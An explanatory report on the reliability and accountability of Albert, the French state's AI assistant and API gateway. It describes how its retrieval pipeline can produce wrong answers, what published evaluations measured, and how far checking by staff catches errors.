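# Reliability and accountability of Albert, the French state's AI assistant

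## What Albert is and how a wrong answer can arise

Albert is the generative AI project of the Direction interministérielle du numérique (DINUM), the directorate that runs shared digital policy and tools for the French state. It began in 2023 as an assistant to help public staff answer citizens' questions about administrative procedures, such as who can claim a benefit, which form to send and by what date. It used large language models, programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and produce new text about a word at a time. The name now mainly refers to Albert API, a gateway through which administrations connect their own software to several such models. Google's ALBERT, an older language model, is unrelated.

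The meaning of "Albert got it wrong" has changed. In 2024 it would have meant that a question-answering tool that drew on official sources had given an adviser a bad reply. In 2026 it may mean that a ministry's software, using documents the ministry chose, sent a request through DINUM's gateway and received a bad text. In public debate, people often also confuse Albert with L'Assistant, a separate conversational tool for state staff.

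### From assistant to gateway

In a speech published by Matignon, the prime minister's office, the prime minister said that an engineer called Ulrich met DINUM's teams in April 2023, wrote the first lines of code that June, and built the system with eight colleagues. DINUM announced Albert on 12 December 2023, which its *Rapport activité 2023* records as the launch date.

"Launch" overstates what happened that day, because DINUM was still developing Albert, according to its press release, *Intelligence artificielle* (2023). The tool was to give personalised replies and show its sources, and volunteer advisers in the France services network would receive it in the following months. The release also gave early results, including satisfaction figures, from a different trial, in which about 1,000 volunteer staff used generative AI to draft replies to citizens' online comments under the Services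 Publics+ programme. Those figures do not measure satisfaction with Albert.

France services is a network of local offices where advisers help people with administrative procedures. It has 2,800 offices, according to a deputy's question published by the Assemblée nationale. The same text says that people who often struggle with procedures tend to have left school before the baccalauréat and to report money trouble. This makes the network a demanding place to test an answering tool, since many visitors come about a rule they could not work out alone and are badly placed to notice when the reply misstates it.

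Etalab, the DINUM department that built this version, opened a code repository for it in February 2024. The one-line description of the repository, *France services backend* (2024), presents Albert as a conversational agent that answers from official French data, while its explanatory note presents Albert as a project to give public staff access to generative models. The meaning of the name was already shifting from the agent to the project. The advisers' screen, Etalab's *franceservices-frontend*, was itself a client of the gateway, an application for querying Albert API from France services offices. Other administrations gained access to the gateway during 2024, according to DINUM's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025).

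The end of the France services test is much harder to date than its beginning. In November 2024 three inspectors at the agriculture ministry, Dufour, Luccioni and Achille (2024), in *Analyse des impacts de l’intelligence artificielle sur les grands métiers du ministère*, still described it as running in several offices. DINUM's annual report, published in September 2025, lists the tool as "Albert MFS" among eight AI products developed with the directorate's incubator. By September 2026 the menu of staff tools on DINUM's AI website listed L'Assistant, AI functions in the state's office suite and a tool called Transcripts, but no France services version. This suggests that DINUM no longer offers it, though a menu is weak evidence. The last recorded change to the code dates from 17 October 2024, but the index that reports it copied the code the next day, so it would not show later work.

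The sources consulted do not say when, how or why the test ended. They do not support the claim that DINUM dropped the tool because of wrong answers, or the claim that it did well and grew into something bigger.

Albert API, by contrast, is clearly in use. DINUM's product page, *Albert API*, described the gateway in September 2026 as the directorate's own instance of OpenGateLLM, open-source software that the French state developed. Through a single access point, it runs several models, some proprietary and some "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download their parameters. It also has ready-made functions for searching documents, reading scanned text and sorting files. More than 70 public projects use it, which together send over 100,000 requests a week. DINUM was still finalising a version with formal security approval for the state's internal data.

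L'Assistant came later and meets a different need. In April 2026 three state inspectorates warned in *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026) that "shadow AI", the use of tools that an administration has not approved, could involve up to 40% of public officials, a figure taken from a study of local authority staff. Their first proposal was to give every public official a secure general-purpose tool. DINUM was already testing one, with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026, according to *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the state directorate for public service reform. On 16 June 2026 the government opened L'Assistant to about a million state staff, according to *Fonction publique* (2026) on the financial news site Boursorama. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT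 interdit aux fonctionnaires*, described the opening as part of a wider plan that bars staff from ChatGPT and similar services and gives them a French model instead.

The sources consulted do not establish whether L'Assistant runs through Albert API. It would be a natural design, since DINUM runs both and had put its 2024 incubator projects on the gateway. But DINUM lists the gateway under shared infrastructure and L'Assistant under tools for staff, without stating whether one calls the other. The traffic figure is weak evidence against a connection, because 100,000 requests a week would be one request for every ten people entitled to use L'Assistant, which is low for a general chatbot. However, the page gives no date for that figure, and many of those people may never have opened the tool. Even if the two share a gateway, findings about one may not apply to the other, because the quality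 of an answer depends heavily on the documents, instructions and model a tool uses, and those can differ between tools on the same gateway.

### How Albert builds an answer, and where each step can fail

A technical annex to the agriculture ministry's report describes how Albert worked in late 2024. Albert used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Dufour and colleagues list the steps but not the faults that can arise in them. The faults below follow from how each step works, and only measurement could show how common each one was in Albert.

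**The source page.** Albert searched administrative databases such as service-public.fr, the state's official information site for citizens. If a benefit ceiling changed in January and the page still shows last year's figure, the reply will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. A RAG system normally searches a prepared copy of its sources, so the reply can also be wrong after editors correct the public page, until somebody refreshes the copy.

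Before the system can use a text, somebody has to restructure it into small blocks, often single paragraphs. According to the annex, each block should contain the minimum context needed to understand it alone. This is a general rule for preparing data, and the annex does not describe how DINUM divided up service-public.fr. The rule is hard to follow because administrative pages put the general condition at the top and the exceptions further down, often in wording that depends on earlier text ("this does not apply to..."). Once separated, such an exception no longer shows what it refers to. The general condition still reads as complete, with no sign that an exception exists. DINUM gives local authorities guides for this work but does not prepare their documents, so on the gateway, less experienced people may be dividing up the texts.

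**Embedding and retrieval.** A specialised model then turns each block into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. The system can do the same to the user's question and look for the blocks whose vectors lie closest. The annex does not name the measure of closeness. A common one is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a block's vector *b*:

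similarity(*q*, *b*) = (*q* · *b*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The value approaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The system ranks the blocks by this value and passes the top few to the language model.

The number measures similarity of subject, but the formula doesn't account for whether a rule applies to the person asking. A paragraph on housing aid for students who live alone and one on housing aid for students who live with their parents will have very similar vectors, because they share a topic and almost all their words, yet the one difference between them may decide the case. So the wrong page, or the wrong paragraph of the right page, can rank first.

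**Writing.** Finally, a language model receives the question and the selected blocks, and writes the reply. At first, Albert used open LLaMA 2 and Mistral models, which DINUM fine-tuned (trained further) on material such as administrative information sheets so that they would answer well in this domain. The model produces a likely continuation word by word, based on the text it has received and written so far and on its training, rather than copying a stored answer. It can therefore leave out a condition that is in the blocks, add one that is not, or merge two, for instance by attaching the income ceiling of one benefit to the age limit of another.

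A model fine-tuned on administrative sheets may retain some of the rules as they stood when it was trained. When a rule changes, DINUM can replace the page in an afternoon, but anything the model retained from the old version stays until someone retrains or replaces the model. Until then, Albert can give an outdated figure alongside a correct source.

**The question.** None of these steps can supply a fact that nobody typed in. At a France services counter, the citizen explains the situation, the adviser turns it into a question, and the system works from that question alone. If the answer depends on whether the citizen lives with a partner, and the citizen didn't mention it because they didn't know it mattered, the reply won't fully reflect their situation. A careful human expert would ask. A model can ask too, but only if its designers or its training lead it to, and the annex mentions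 no such step.

### Why a cited source does not rule out hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. A reply can be false even though it matches its source exactly, because the source is out of date, and a reply with no support in any source is occasionally true by luck. A trade union text printed with Dufour and colleagues' report attributes hallucinations to unrepresentative or obsolete training data. Such data can cause errors, but they are only one of many causes. For example, a model working from a current page can still add a condition that the page does not contain.

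Retrieval lowers the risk of a wrong answer. When the relevant paragraph is in the model's input, the model no longer has to reconstruct a ceiling or a deadline from its parameters, and it is by far most likely to write the figure given in the text. A citation also lets the adviser open the page and check the answer. These are good reasons for the transparency about sources that DINUM promised in December 2023.

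A link under a reply normally shows which document the system retrieved, not whether every sentence in the reply follows from it. Four sentences may be based on the document while a fifth comes from the model's parameters, and the same link appears under all five. The link also looks the same when the document is outdated or concerns a related but different benefit. It can't point to pages the system didn't retrieve, so the reply gives no sign of an exception stated on one of them.

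### One wrong reply, two different faults

The following case is invented, including the benefit, the page and the numbers.

An official page describes a "winter heating grant". Its first paragraph opens the grant to households with an income below €18,000 a year, both tenants and owners. A passage much further down, under the heading "Special cases", reads: "Occupants covered by a collective contract are excluded. The building manager files the request." A tenant comes to a France services office. She earns €15,000 and her heating is included in her rent, because the whole building has one contract. The adviser types in both facts and asks whether she can apply. The correct answer is no, because the building manager has to file the request.

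Suppose first that the error comes from how the page was cut into blocks. The "Special cases" paragraph became a block without its page title, so it doesn't contain the words "winter heating grant", and it uses the term "collective contract" where the adviser wrote "included in her rent". Its similarity to the question is 0.52, lower than the paragraphs on income (0.84), how to apply (0.71) and when the money arrives (0.66). The system passes only the top three to the model, whose answer accurately reflects them: "Yes. Her income is below the €18,000 ceiling, so she can apply online."

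Now suppose the text was cut well, so that each block carries its page title and heading. The exception scores 0.78 and reaches the model along with the paragraphs on income and on how to apply. But the model fails to connect "included in her rent" with "collective contract", leaves out the exception, and writes: "Yes. Her income is below the €18,000 ceiling, so she can apply online."

The two replies are identical and cite the same genuine page. An adviser who opens the link and reads only the paragraph on income will find the reply confirmed both times. But the two faults need different repairs. In the first case, a better model would change little because the model never received the exception. DINUM, or whoever prepared the documents, has to divide the page differently or pass more blocks to the model. In the second case, dividing the page differently would not help. The remedy is a different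 model or stricter instructions, tested on questions whose answers depend on exceptions. A system with neither fault could also answer "yes" if the adviser had left out the detail about the rent. Because the reply is the same in all three cases, telling them apart requires a record of the question as the adviser typed it and of the blocks the model received.

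## What the evaluations measured and what they left out

DINUM does not appear to have published an accuracy or hallucination rate for Albert on administrative or legal questions, so there is no public figure for how often it gave answers like the one about the heating grant. Existing evaluations mostly cover other tools and measure how satisfied people were and how fast they worked.

### No published score for Albert

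DINUM had the tools to score Albert. Etalab's *EvalAP* is a platform for testing language models, where users can browse datasets, models, metrics and experiments. Neither its public code page nor the introduction to the project's code package, Etalab's *Albert*, has results for Albert. In May 2024 the team also uploaded AgentPublic's *MCQ-eval*, a spreadsheet apparently of multiple-choice questions, to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Its name suggests a test, but no scores accompany it. DINUM may well have tested Albert and kept the results internal.

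Developers usually report test results in a model card, the document that describes a model's training and intended use. AgentPublic, the French administrations' shared Hugging Face account, lists two current Albert models, Albert Light (*albertlight-7b*) and Guillaume Tell (*guillaumetell-7b*). In 2024 Albert Light's model card was 75 bytes long and gave only the licence, task and language. Guillaume Tell's files include a training script, prompts and a reference corpus, but none has a name that suggests it contains test results.

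Guillaume Tell's own card is much longer. A summary of it on the hosting service Featherless, *guillaumetell-7b* (2024), mentions tests with five fixed sources but gives no accuracy rate. The summary may have left out a score, so this is weaker evidence than the nearly empty card. A test with fixed sources would show how well the model writes from documents it is given, but not whether Albert finds the right page.

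DINUM's annual report for 2024 gives the volume of activity for three of the AI products it supported that year: 5,500 hours of video transcribed, up to 1,000 requests a day on a site for comparing models, and 68 million road photographs. The report also lists Albert MFS but gives no figure for it.

The nearest thing to a public claim is on the Albert API product page, where DINUM reports very positive feedback on ease of use, reliability and performance. DINUM doesn't say who gave the feedback, how many people did, or what it asked them. "Reliability" may mean only that the service stays up and responds to every request, which is what developers who connect software to a gateway normally mean by the word. Albert API could be reliable in that sense even if a model behind it misstated the rules on housing benefit.

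Feedback is also a weak measure of accuracy because people report only the errors they notice. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government described an iterative approach to AI trials, with quick adjustments in response to comments from the field. That approach can fix reported errors, but an adviser who misses the exception on the heating grant page won't know to report one.

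### The Senate's assessment in 2024

Before the France services version reached the offices, Senators Rambaud and Vermeillet (2024) examined it in *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude*. They called the network an excellent place for such a tool, because advisers cannot know every procedure, but they considered the model DINUM had chosen old and weak. It was Mistral 7B, the smallest model from the French company Mistral AI. The senators objected that DINUM was paying for complex fine-tuning when larger models did far better without it. They argued that a preference for "sovereign" technology might make sense for sensitive data, but that these information sheets were public.

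They also judged that the technology was not mature enough, and that DINUM had not mastered it well enough, for citizens to use Albert directly. They cited hallucination as one reason and preferred to keep a member of staff between Albert and the citizen.

The senators assessed the plan for Albert in April 2024, when DINUM expected to deploy it in the middle of the year. Their report contains no test of Albert's answers. It also gives no score to support their remark that ChatGPT already answered most general questions about French public services satisfactorily. Their comparison of models is out of date, since newer models have long since replaced Mistral 7B and GPT-4.

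Rambaud and Vermeillet also drew a distinction that has held up better, between tasks that suit a probabilistic system, such as summarising, translating and drafting, and tasks with a single right answer, such as assessing eligibility for social aid. They would not entrust the second kind to AI, but many questions at a France services counter are of that kind. Answering "Can she apply?", for example, requires an assessment of eligibility, even though the question sounds like a request for information.

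### The Services Publics+ figures belong to another tool

The figures most likely to be mistaken for Albert's results come from the December 2023 press release. After two months of the Services Publics+ trial, DINUM reported that the average time to reply to a citizen's comment had fallen from 7 days to 3, that 74% of users were satisfied with the reply, and that 70% of staff felt positive about the tool. AI had helped with half of the replies in the participating services. The release describes Albert separately, as something DINUM was developing "in parallel".

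The trial did not use an Albert model. According to Rambaud and Vermeillet, DINUM built the tool on Claude 2, a model from the American company Anthropic. (They call it open, but it was proprietary.) They also wrote that the trial seemed less conclusive than reported, that staff had trouble adopting the tool, and that the government had stopped talking about it. They offer no data for this, so their account is an impression, as the favorable one is.

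DITP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service des usagers et des agents* (2025) reports that the average delay had fallen from 19 days to 3, that 68% of users found replies written with AI useful, compared with 57% for replies written without it, and that 75% of staff considered the tool helpful. The three state inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), repeat the figures for the delay.

The baseline delay changed from 7 days to 19 between the two releases, and DITP doesn't explain why. The later figure may cover more services or a different period. The delay fell by a little over half from the first baseline, but by a factor of six from the second.

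The comparison between 68% and 57% is more informative than the earlier 74%, which had no baseline. It still doesn't isolate the quality of the text, because the same reply is more useful after 3 days than after 19, and staff may have used AI for the easier comments. The task is also very different from Albert's. Citizens use the platform to describe their experience of a public service, and a good reply often needs courtesy and the right contact details more than a ruling on who qualifies for a benefit.

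It is unclear whether an Albert model later replaced Claude. DITP names no model in its 2025 release, and the OECD (2025) lists Services Publics+ and Albert as separate initiatives. DINUM's engineers did make models for the programme, though this doesn't show which model staff used. AgentPublic has albert-spp-8b, where "spp" fits the initials of Services Publics+, and *fabrique-reference-2*, which was explicitly designed to write such replies.

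The card for fabrique-reference-2 contains a rare public remark about hallucination. In one of its three modes, the model searches for earlier replies by the same institution and bases its answer on them. AgentPublic states that this "should solve most hallucinations linked to contact data and links", provided that similar replies already exist. This is the developer's expectation, given without hallucination rates measured before or after. The claim also covers only phone numbers and web links, not legal conditions, and a model that reuses old replies will reuse any mistakes in them.

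### The 2026 evaluation of L'Assistant

The most substantial published evaluation is DITP's study of L'Assistant. DITP's behavioural science unit worked on it with DINUM, the economic and finance ministries, the justice ministry, and researchers from laboratories linked to Inria, INSA Rennes and CNRS. The outside researchers are some safeguard, but the study is not an independent audit because DINUM helped evaluate its own tool.

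The evidence came from questionnaires, 19 or 20 interviews (DITP gives both numbers) and three focus groups with 33 participants in all. DITP acknowledges that the respondents were not representative of the civil service as a whole. About 86% belonged to category A, the top of the three staff categories, 35% were managers, and only 20% were beginners with generative AI. Responses in the finance ministries fell from 1,359 in December 2025 to 874 in March and 465 in June. If people who lost interest in the tool also stopped answering, the later results look better than they should.

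Most testers liked it:

- 75% found L'Assistant useful for their job, and 65% would recommend it to a colleague.
- 66% felt that it saved them time.
- 56% used tools such as ChatGPT less at work because of it.
- 57% thought that other generative AI met their needs better.

When DITP asked staff in the finance ministries about risks in June, 76% named potential errors and 60% named leaks of sensitive data. Lack of trust in the reliability of the answers also topped the list of obstacles to using the tool. These figures show that staff worry about errors, but not how many errors there were.

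In a small experiment during the focus groups, each participant did one task without L'Assistant and then another with it. The tasks were replying to a chain of emails and summarizing a six-page document. Two markers independently graded the texts out of 20 against criteria set in advance.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Mark without AI | Mark with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to emails | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
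| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

Before rounding, the average saving was 2.5 minutes on the email and 5.4 on the summary. Marks rose by 0.95 and 1.28 points.

These gains are modest, and the sample was very small. The 33 participants were split between two orders of tasks, so each average is based on about 16 texts, and DITP reports no margin of error. Different people wrote the email with and without AI, so a few quick writers in one group could account for much of a 2.5-minute gap. Everybody used L'Assistant on their second task, when they may have warmed up or begun to tire. DITP warns that the focus-group results come from volunteers in conditions only partly like real work, and that they can in no case be generalised to all public staff.

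The study also provides little evidence about the kind of question that France services advisers put to Albert. About 71% of the uses DITP classified involved producing something, such as a draft, a summary or a table, and only 28% were requests for information, an explanation or advice. So the satisfaction figures mainly reflect use as a writing aid. DITP did not check whether L'Assistant's answers about the law were correct.

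#### Contrepoints' criticism

Two weeks after the government opened L'Assistant to a million staff, the free-market news site Contrepoints published a critical article based on the 57% figure, *L'État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents* (Carbon, 2026). Carbon acknowledged the favourable results but argued that the government's publicity had left out the result that mattered. Carbon also wrote that staff will probably go on using ChatGPT or Gemini if the tool does not improve quickly.

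That is a fair use of the number, because people who think a forbidden tool is better have a reason to keep using it, and the 56% who had cut back on such tools had not necessarily given them up. But the evaluation doesn't support the headline's claim that the state chose an AI that meets its staff's needs badly. Together, the 75% and the 57% suggest roughly that the tool is useful but second best. Carbon also attributes the 57% to state staff in general, although the figure describes testers in two ministerial groups, and calls the evaluation independent although DINUM took part in it.

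The tester whom Carbon quotes found L'Assistant's answers a little short and less detailed than ChatGPT's. This criticism does not apply to Albert, and it is not really about accuracy, since an answer's length and structure do not determine whether it is correct.

### Why satisfaction, speed and marks do not measure correctness

The tenant whom the tool wrongly tells to apply for the heating grant would probably leave the office satisfied, since the answer was quick, clear and in her favour. She might well have been less pleased with the correct answer, that she cannot apply herself. The adviser would have saved time, and a marker who graded the text for style and structure would have little to criticise. The error would be discovered only when the authority refused her application, long after any survey.

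Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* describes the same gap in leading models, though Giskard sells AI testing and so has an interest in the matter. In one example, a model was asked about a nonexistent agreement between France and Italy and supplied confident details instead of correcting the premise. A reader without expertise in the subject could not tell that the agreement did not exist, and would probably have rated the answer highly.

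The marks in the L'Assistant study come closer to measuring quality, because people other than the user awarded them. But participants received the document they had to summarise. They did not have to find the right legal text, check that it was still in force or apply it to the person at the counter, all of which are necessary to answer a legal question.

### What a test of correctness would involve

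A proper test would start with questions that specialists have already answered. DINUM could collect real questions from France services offices and ask experts in each benefit to write the correct answers, each with its date and the paragraph that decides the case. The set would need many questions about exceptions and recently changed rules. It would also need questions that leave out a decisive fact, which Albert should ask for, and questions that the official sources don't answer, where Albert should say so.

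*Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (2026) describes a system whose instructions give a good idea of how strict the marking should be. They rank the legal sources by authority: bilateral agreements first, then the immigration code, the employment code and finally the Service-Public website. For an Algerian national, the Franco-Algerian agreement of 1968 takes precedence over the immigration code, so a reply that quoted the code perfectly could still be wrong. The model must also cite the exact article and abstain when no authoritative source supports its advice. An examiner could use each of these instructions as a marking criterion.

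The test should also record whether the system retrieved the deciding paragraph, separately from whether the answer was right. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Open French Law RAG*, an experiment with more than 800,000 articles of French law, took this approach, examining the type and frequency of errors, whether the system found the relevant sources and how its replies used them. For Albert, this would distinguish errors caused by a badly divided page from those that occurred because the model failed to apply an exception.

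Two rates then belong side by side:

error rate = wrong answers / answers given

abstention rate = refusals to answer / questions asked

The error rate alone can mislead, because a system that refuses every question makes no errors but is useless. An overall average can also mislead when errors are concentrated in harder questions. If a tool gets 2% of 800 simple questions wrong and 25% of 200 questions that involve an exception, it makes 66 errors in 1,000, or 6.6%, but people with complicated cases face a one-in-four risk of a wrong answer.

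*IRA-Bench*, by a developer known as Cle07, found such differences between subjects when it tested two models on 919 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams of France's regional institutes of administration. The models had similar overall accuracy, but both did better on international and digital topics than on administrative and legal ones. Albert was not tested. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than the ones people ask at a public service counter, because the right answer is among the options and the model doesn't have to notice when a fact is missing.

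The number of questions also affects how precisely a test measures the error rate. With 15 errors in 300 answers, the measured rate is 5%, and the true rate plausibly lies between about 3% and 8%. Even a system that makes no errors on 30 questions could have a true error rate of nearly 10%. Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the testers should ask each one more than once. Two specialists should mark the replies without knowing which system wrote them. Human advisers make mistakes too, so the specialists should also mark replies from advisers who had only the ordinary search on service-public.fr, to show how advisers perform without Albert.

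DINUM could test the models on its gateway, but each project that uses Albert API would still have to test its own tool, and retest it after changing the model, the documents or the instructions.

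## Whether checking by staff stops wrong answers

While such tests are missing, the adviser is the main protection against a wrong answer. DINUM built Albert for public staff so that a person could check each answer before a citizen relied on it. How well this protects citizens depends on what staff have to check and whether they can check it with someone waiting at the counter.

### What DINUM asks of staff

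The current instructions are in DINUM's *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État*, which appeared in June 2026. It has five principles:

1. AI assists, but staff remain responsible for their decisions.
2. Staff may process sensitive data only with tools that their administration has authorised.
3. They tell recipients when they have used AI.
4. They use AI only where it helps, and watch for bias, copyright problems and environmental cost.
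5. They train themselves to use it.

Under the first principle, a member of staff must validate everything the AI produces, and the check must be stricter for legal documents, individual decisions and anything that involves personal data. If staff cannot verify the result at their own level, DINUM tells them to consider not using AI at all.

Staff must not publish generated text without rereading it, set up AI to email citizens without supervision, or give it access to critical systems without their approval. They must not put a citizen's file into a free commercial chatbot. They also must not use AI to sort or assess job applications unless their administration has formally approved a framework for it.

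Whether staff must tell the citizen that they used AI depends on how much the AI did. If it only rephrased or corrected an employee's text, no notice is necessary. If it produced the content of a letter or an analysis, the guide requires a notice, even if the employee edited the text afterwards. A citizen who talks to a chatbot directly must know that it is one. None of the guide's examples covers an adviser who reads a generated answer aloud at a counter, which is how many people would have received an answer from Albert.

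DINUM states that the guide has no regulatory force. It is a common reference, and a ministry's own charter takes priority where one exists. By contrast, Région académique Île-de-France's *Charte d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which lists Albert API among the available tools, is compulsory for the education region's staff. They must check all generated content before they use it or pass it on.

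The guide is a poor fit for Albert's original users, the advisers in France services offices. DINUM addressed it to state staff, but local authorities, associations and La Poste run many of these offices and employ their advisers. The guide recommends L'Assistant and two transcription tools, and doesn't mention Albert.

### What an adviser needs in order to catch an error

An adviser can catch a wrong answer only if they have a source to compare it with, enough knowledge to see the difference, and time to check.

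DINUM warns that the sources a RAG tool displays are not always relevant or accurate, and that staff must verify the information independently. Checking is fairly easy in the guide's examples. A human resources officer who has L'Assistant simplify a circular keeps the circular open and checks each rule against it, and a legal officer compares a summary with the law it summarises. Both supplied the text themselves, so they know it is the right one. An adviser who uses Albert receives a page that the system chose, and so has to judge whether it is the right page as well as whether the answer is correct.

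Assemblée nationale (2026) gives more specific advice for legal questions. It advises checking that the answer comes from French law and not from another French-speaking country's, that the cited articles exist, and that they are in force. It recommends Légifrance, the official site for French law, as the reference. These checks are quick and would expose an invented article, but not the wrong answer about the heating grant, which cited a real, current French page and left out an exception further down the page.

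A different display might help with that. *Vers des interfaces favorisant l'engagement critique des utilisateurs* (Dadić and Ermakova, 2025) notes that users often find hallucinations hard to spot. It describes a prototype that highlights the key claims in an answer and gives access to sources that contradict them as well as sources that support them. For the heating grant, a contradicting source would be the "Special cases" paragraph, which the adviser needs to see. The prototype would still have to find that paragraph, so it could fail for the same reason the answer did.

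The requirement for knowledge is harder to meet. DINUM tells staff not to give AI a task that they could not do themselves. This is sensible, but it excludes much of what Albert was for, since no adviser can know every procedure. An adviser who has never handled a survivor's pension, for example, needs Albert's answer more than an experienced colleague does, but is less able to see what is missing from it.

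Training could narrow the gap, but employers have trained only a minority of staff. In DITP's *Perception des agents publics sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), a survey of public staff about AI in general, 89% of respondents used AI at work and 31% said their employer had trained them. Some 55% used tools outside the official framework, where an administration is unlikely to know whether anyone checks the output. The courses that DINUM recommends are mostly introductions to AI and to writing instructions for it. They can teach an adviser to doubt an answer, but not the rules needed to check it, such as which benefits exclude tenants on a collective heating contract.

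Still, a trained adviser can do things that no other step in the process can, such as asking about a partner or a change of address the citizen hasn't mentioned. The adviser can also read the whole official page rather than just the paragraph under the link, or call the body that pays the benefit. Another option is to decline to answer and send the person to a specialist, which is far better than making a confident mistake. For errors that come from an incomplete question, the adviser is probably the best safeguard available. But each of these steps takes time, and an adviser who sees a fluent answer with an official link under it has little reason to take any of them.

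### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over their own judgement. Because of it, the adviser may follow a wrong answer despite having reason to doubt it, or may stop looking for problems because the tool hasn't flagged any.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied a similar question with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. One task was a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The drop was larger among those who had also received a short training in how to use the model, so some kinds of training may make people trust AI more without making them better at checking it.

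The evidence from public administration is less alarming. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used against families on childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. The finding also doesn't mean that they checked the predictions well, since people can defer too much to both experts and algorithms.

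Neither experiment closely resembles work at a France services counter. The consultants had to solve a problem rather than check a reply against an official page, and the Dutch participants saw a prediction rather than fluent text. Together, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that a person checking the answers will catch most errors, but they don't give a figure that applies to Albert.

Staff may also check answers less carefully as the models improve. An adviser will keep looking for mistakes if every fifth answer contains one, but will probably start skimming after reading 200 correct answers in a row.

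### Supervision debt

In its evaluation of L'Assistant, DITP uses "debt" for drawbacks that appear only after a tool has started to save time. It identifies 13 such debts, including supervision debt, the extra work of checking, correcting and validating what the AI produces. One manager said the tool generally saves managers no time "parce que je dois tout valider" (because I have to validate everything).

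That is one person's remark, and most testers felt that they saved time, but both can be true in the same office. If an employee drafts a letter in five minutes instead of fifteen, and the manager then spends ten minutes checking a text whose reasoning neither of them worked out, the employee has saved ten minutes and the office has saved none. A survey that asks people about their own tasks will record the employee's saving more easily than the net result for the office.

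The debt also gives advisers a reason to check less, since that is the quickest way to recover the time. Skipping a check usually has no visible consequence, because most answers are right. If an administration relies on AI to shorten waiting times and on staff to verify every answer, the time spent verifying reduces the time saved.

DITP also lists cognitive debt, the gradual loss of understanding and judgement when people delegate their reasoning to AI. Advisers who stop looking up rules themselves would lose the knowledge they need to notice a wrong answer. DITP presents these debts as risks to anticipate and did not measure them.

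### What happens to an error that someone catches

When an adviser catches a mistake, one citizen gets the right answer, but the next benefits only if the adviser reports the mistake and somebody fixes the page, the search or the model.

DINUM asks developers who report a problem with Albert API to give the time, a request identifier or log extracts, the error code, the model and a minimal way to reproduce the fault. These details are useful when a gateway has stopped responding, but a wrong answer about housing benefit normally comes with no error code. To report one usefully, an adviser would need to send the question, the answer, the documents that the system retrieved and the correct rule, most likely to the team that runs the tool rather than to DINUM. DINUM's page marks its entry on the developer support channel "à vérifier" (to be checked).

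The records that staff keep may not be enough to explain a wrong answer either. DINUM tells staff who used AI to help with an important administrative decision to note the tool, the result it proposed, their decision and their reasons. The list doesn't include the exact question or the retrieved passages, so nobody could trace the cause of the heating grant error from it.

### Why two rates matter

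The number of wrong answers that reach citizens depends on how often the tool is wrong and on how often staff notice:

wrong answers that reach citizens = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that staff correct before passing them on to citizens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Albert gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If staff catch 80% of the wrong answers, 10 reach citizens, and if they catch 50%, 25 reach citizens.

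| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Share that staff catch | Wrong answers that reach citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 |

More wrong answers can reach citizens even when the tool makes fewer errors. In the last row, the tool gives 20 wrong answers, down from 50, but staff have come to trust it and catch only 30% of them. As a result, 14 wrong answers reach citizens, more than in the first row.

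An average catch rate can also hide which kinds of errors staff miss. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong answers contain something obvious, like a dead link or an absurd amount, and the other 20 leave out an exception. Staff catch all 30 obvious errors and 10 of the omissions. Their catch rate is 80%, but all 10 wrong answers they miss concern people with unusual cases.

Staff can also change correct answers to wrong ones. If they do this to 2% of the 950 correct answers, they add 19 errors, nearly twice as many as the 10 they miss at a catch rate of 80%. A test of human review should count these added errors too.

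DINUM does not appear to have published what share of Albert's wrong answers staff catch. Its listing for an April 2025 feedback session on two AI assistants, one for France services staff and one for labour law information services, contains no results. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) reports failure rates for two Chinese models available on Albert API. On twenty questions that probe for Chinese state propaganda, each asked twenty times in French, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to answer or repeated Beijing's line 86% of the time. That is a serious defect, but the figure can't be used as an error rate for questions about French benefits, because the test covered subjects like Tibet and Xinjiang and DINUM advised using the model only for code.

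Researchers can measure the error rate of a tool in use. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) describes such a measurement of a RAG system at an investment fund, which counted hallucinations, off-topic replies, faulty citations and refusals to answer. The researchers combined human marking with a language model as a judge, drawing on prediction-powered inference. In the basic form of this method, the judge marks every reply, specialists mark a small sample, and the difference between their error rates on that sample corrects the judge's overall rate. If the judge flags 8% of 10,000 replies, but on a sample of 300 it flags 9% where specialists find 6%, the estimate is 8% + (6% − 9%) = 5%.

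DINUM's *Guides* include a handbook on building RAG assistants, with chapters on evaluation by subject experts, reference datasets and continuous evaluation. So DINUM already encourages project teams to do at least part of this work.

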